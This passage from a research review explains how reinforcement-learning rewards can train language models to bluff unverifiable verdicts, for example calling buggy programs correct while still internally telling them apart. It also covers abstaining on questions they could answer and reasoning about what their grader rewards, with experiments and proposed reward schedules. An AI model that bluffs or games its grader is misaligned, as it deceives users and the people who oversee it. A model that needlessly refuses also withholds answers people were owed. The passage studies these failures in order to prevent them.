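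Suppose half the prompts have a margin of +0.2 for truth, but the learner answers them truthfully only 5% of the time. Their average push toward truth is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.2, or about 0.01. On the other half, the margin is −0.1 and the learner gives both answers equally often, so the average push is 0.5 × 0.5 × −0.1, or −0.025. If every update moves all prompts alike, truthful answers become less likely on every prompt, even though the reward model scores them higher on average. This happens because prompts on which the learner is undecided get more weight than those it already tends to answer untruthfully. A one-axis learner with a single belief for all prompts also pools its evidence, but it doesn't give undecided prompts this extra weight.

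How much real prompts interfere with each other depends on what their answers have in common. Dates such as 1869 and 1871 share little with the answers to other questions, but a habit of hedging, or of never hedging, could spread to many of them. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments use tasks where the answers overlap almost completely, because the model gives one of the same two verdicts on every item.

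### Paying for claims that nobody can check

Tests can confirm that a Python function is buggy, by running an input on which it fails, but no number of them can confirm that it is correct. Basing the reward on tests therefore reinforces the verdict CORRECT on every buggy program whose bug the tests miss.

Bottman and Oblomkov build this flaw into their reward. The reward is b for CORRECT, which is never checked, r for BUGGY with a counterexample that works, and zero for BUGGY with one that fails. On a buggy program, answering CORRECT is a bluff that always receives b, while an honest attempt succeeds with probability v and receives v × r on average. These average rewards correspond to p_F and p_T respectively, so on a buggy program considered alone, the gradient favours honesty when the reward ratio, v r/b, is above 1.

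Correct programs complicate the comparison. There, CORRECT is the right verdict, and reinforcing it also makes the bluff more likely on buggy programs. To a first approximation, a GRPO step increases honesty if and only if

v r/b > 1 + κ

Here v gives more weight to buggy programs on which the model is still undecided, and κ measures the pull from correct programs:

κ = s × (W_o c)/(W_t b)

The coupling s measures how strongly an update on a correct program changes the verdict on a buggy one, relative to an update on another buggy program. W_o measures how undecided the model is across the correct programs, and W_t does the same for the buggy ones. Each is the sum of h(1 − h) over those programs, where h is the probability of answering BUGGY. On a correct program, the wrong verdict receives c less reward than the right one. For a 3-billion-parameter coding model, s was 0.89, W_o/W_t was 1.04,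 and c equalled b, which makes κ about 0.92. The reward ratio therefore had to be nearly 2 for honesty to rise from the first step.

Most of the experiments used Datalog, a simple logic language. The model had to say whether a goal followed from given facts and rules, and support its answer with a proof or a complete list of what does follow. A program can check both, so a sensible scheme would reward only valid support. Models trained that way stayed 90% to 99.5% honest. To imitate the coding problem, Bottman and Oblomkov gave a reward of 0.6 for an unproved claim that the goal followed.

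### Where honesty survives

They tested the simple comparison, whether the pay ratio is above or below 1, in seven conditions. Honesty is the share of held-out items on which the model gives the honest verdict when bluffing is possible. They counted a run as surviving if honesty ended at 60% or more and as collapsing if it ended at 20% or less. "Sharpened" models had already trained on a reward given only for valid support, which raised v. The pay ratios use the value of v before the main training.

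| Condition | v before training | Collapses at a pay ratio of | Survives at a pay ratio of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.77 | No collapse seen | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
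| Abstention, school mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a pay ratio above 1 ended in collapse. The simple comparison is therefore a good first guide, but it is rough because most endpoints of these ranges come from a single run. The models were also small (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) and trained for only 30 to 200 steps.

### Improvement against bluffing

When the pay ratio is below 1, bluffing earns more reward and honest attempts become rarer. But the checker rewards honest attempts only when they succeed, so the remaining ones get better. Honesty recovers if v rises far enough before these attempts disappear, which is the race the paper's title refers to.

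To test whether improvement was responsible, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control they call the lottery. It gives a reward of r for an honest verdict at random, with probability equal to the starting model's v, whether or not the supporting evidence is valid. The expected reward is the same at the start, but it does not increase as the model improves.

At a pay ratio of 0.95 on two-step Datalog, honesty fell and then recovered in all four runs under the checker, ending at 68% to 85%, while all four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. Under the checker, v rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the pay ratio to about 1.07. Attempting easier items accounted for about 1 point of the 12-point rise in the validity of the model's attempts. Across nine matched pairs below a ratio of 1, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five checked runs survived, two ended in between and two collapsed.

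The lottery tests the informed learner's rule more cleanly because its reward rates stay fixed. Honesty survived in two more lottery runs, at ratios of 1.07 and 3, so all eleven runs ended on the side the rule predicts. The runs at 0.95 also count against the one-axis model. In those runs, the average reward was 0.57 for an honest verdict and 0.60 for a bluff. If we read these rewards as approval rates, both are above one half, and a one-axis learner that began almost entirely honest, as the trained model did, would have stayed honest, but the trained model collapsed into bluffing. The comparison is loose because the rewards were not simple approvals and updates on the other items also pushed the model towards bluffing.

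Just below the threshold, chance decides whether an individual run survives. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two checked runs survived, although the two had looked alike for the first 30 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov built a simulation to predict the odds of survival. Before running the experiment on three-step Datalog at a ratio of 0.92, they recorded the simulation's forecast that each of three checked runs had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving. None survived, though all three ended well above the lottery runs.

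Xu and colleagues' theorem does not allow for such a recovery because it assumes that approval rates never change. With a real reward model, p_T could likewise rise if practice makes the learner's truthful answers clearer or better supported, but practice could just as well make its false answers more likely to be approved.

### Too little pay and too much

Runs with a pay ratio between 1 and 1 + κ become less honest at first. On two-step Datalog, 1 + κ began at about 3.7 because the model was still undecided on many of the items whose goal did follow. As it settled on the right verdict for those items, κ shrank, and 1 + κ fell below the pay ratio between steps 11 and 18. Honesty didn't start to rise until steps 29 to 34, partly because the optimizer carries some of its earlier direction forward. At pay ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% before recovering.

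The dip was much deeper on code. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the Qwen model called buggy fell from 66% to 0%, then recovered only to 39% by the end of training at step 100. If the run had stopped at step 40, it would have looked as if training with this reward led the model to bluff.

When the team trained the same model on buggy programs alone, the dip disappeared and honesty was 92% after ten steps. But by step 30, the model also called every correct program buggy. Including correct programs in training had made the model more likely to bluff, but it had also limited how often the model called programs buggy.

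Raising the reward for honest verdicts can do similar damage. From the measured couplings, Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that above a reward ratio of about 2.2, the push from buggy programs would outweigh the push from correct ones. At a ratio of 2, the two code models called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, close to where they had started. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% correct. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a related result from Cheng and colleagues, who trained a model against sycophancy by rewarding correct true-or-false verdicts. The share of true statements that the model called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%. A score that counts only the falsehoods a model catches would not show this increase.

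### Generous pay, then less

A model that has already improved can stay honest at a reward level that would have made it dishonest at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore propose training with a high reward for checked answers until v has risen, then cutting r while keeping the ratio above 1 for the improved model.

The three-step Datalog model was improved, raising v from 0.66 to 0.77, and the reward was then cut to a level equivalent to a ratio of 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the improved one. In three runs, honesty was at least 67% at every evaluation and ended between 78% and 82%. Without the initial phase of higher reward, it fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%.

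The schedule was also tested on two-step proofs, with and without a checker in the generous phase. With the checker, the model stayed at least 89% honest after the cut. With the lottery, v had not risen by then, and honesty dropped to 29% before recovering to 83%. In that one run, the generous reward alone was enough for an eventual recovery, but the model bluffed heavily first.

The collapsed models' internal activity still distinguished goals that followed from those that did not. A simple classifier had been fitted to make this distinction from the two-step model's internal activity before training. Applied unchanged to the ten collapsed models, it ranked a random pair of items, one of each kind, correctly 92% to 99% of the time. Its original cutoff no longer worked, because training had shifted the scores of the items on which the models now bluffed. "Bluffing" is therefore a fair description,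 and more training data about the facts would not obviously have helped.

### Collapse into abstention

When a reward penalises errors, "I don't know" can become the safe option and replace honest attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error. Adding λ to all three rewards turns this into the earlier problem, with b = λ and r = 1 + λ. The pay ratio is then 1 when λ = v/(1 − v), which is Chow's rule. For this model, that value of λ is 2.34.

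| Penalty, as a multiple of 2.34 | Pay ratio | Abstentions on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (two runs) | 1.90 | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 3% |
| 1.25 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 4 (two runs) | 0.78 | 99% or more |

In the run at 1.25 times the threshold, the model kept answering because its accuracy on the training problems it attempted rose above the 75% it needed. At four times the threshold, it needed 90% but reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other before it stopped answering. By the end, it abstained even on problems it had solved eight times out of eight before training.

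Che and colleagues explain how training can stop a model from giving answers that would have earned points. If each question had its own independent log-odds of being answered, the model would end close to the right decision on each, apart from the effect of the drift penalty. But questions share weights. When answering everything loses points on average, training on the hard questions lowers the model's general tendency to answer, which makes it less likely to answer the easy questions too.

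The penalty for leaving the starting model cannot do much to stop the slide towards abstention, because its gradient contains the same factor as the reward gradient, the probability of answering multiplied by the probability of abstaining. Both gradients shrink as abstention approaches 100%. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so the training chart shows steady improvement.

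In their main experiment, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of short factual questions built so that answering everything lost points. On 500 held-out questions where the model was highly accurate, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that interference from those questions caused the collapse.

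One run of a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10, kept refusing for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on most of these questions. So the collapse isn't always permanent, but few developers would wait that long. These models used a designated first word to indicate whether they were answering or refusing, and Che and colleagues have not tested refusals in free text.

He and colleagues found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can hide the size of the penalty. When attempts are rare, it also moves the threshold above which training encourages answering. If a group of eight contains one attempt and seven abstentions, the attempt gets an adjusted score of +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the penalty, so training encourages any answer with more than an even chance of being right. With a penalty of 4.5, the intended threshold is 82%, so training encourages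 guesses that have between a 50% and 82% chance of being right when it should discourage them. *TruthRL* and *TIAR*, which reported no runaway abstention, both used a penalty of 1, for which the intended threshold is also 50%.

As a remedy, Che and colleagues make the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and withhold low-confidence answers only when people use the model. They combine a reward for correctness with a Brier score, much as Damani and colleagues do, but give correctness twice the weight. With this reward, the smaller model was confident enough to answer about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

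The mechanism isn't specific to abstention. If a reward model favoured polished falsehoods on enough prompts, training could, through shared weights, also suppress truthful answers on prompts where the reward model favoured truth. If the starting model had been truthful, the drift penalty would similarly stop holding it to truthful answers. Che and colleagues did not test that case.

### When the learner reasons about its reward

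The gradient makes each answer more or less likely depending on its reward. It can do the same to habits of reasoning, including the habit of working out what the grader will reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common. *Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided that training is diverse enough.

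Mistaken beliefs about the reward can therefore affect training again. A model that reasons about its grader could believe that a grader that approves of polish must disapprove of truth, and so rarely produce a plain true answer. The gradient would still favour truth whenever the reward model approved it more often, but there would be few true answers to reinforce. The gradient could weaken the mistaken reasoning only if the model sometimes reasoned differently and earned more approval as a result.
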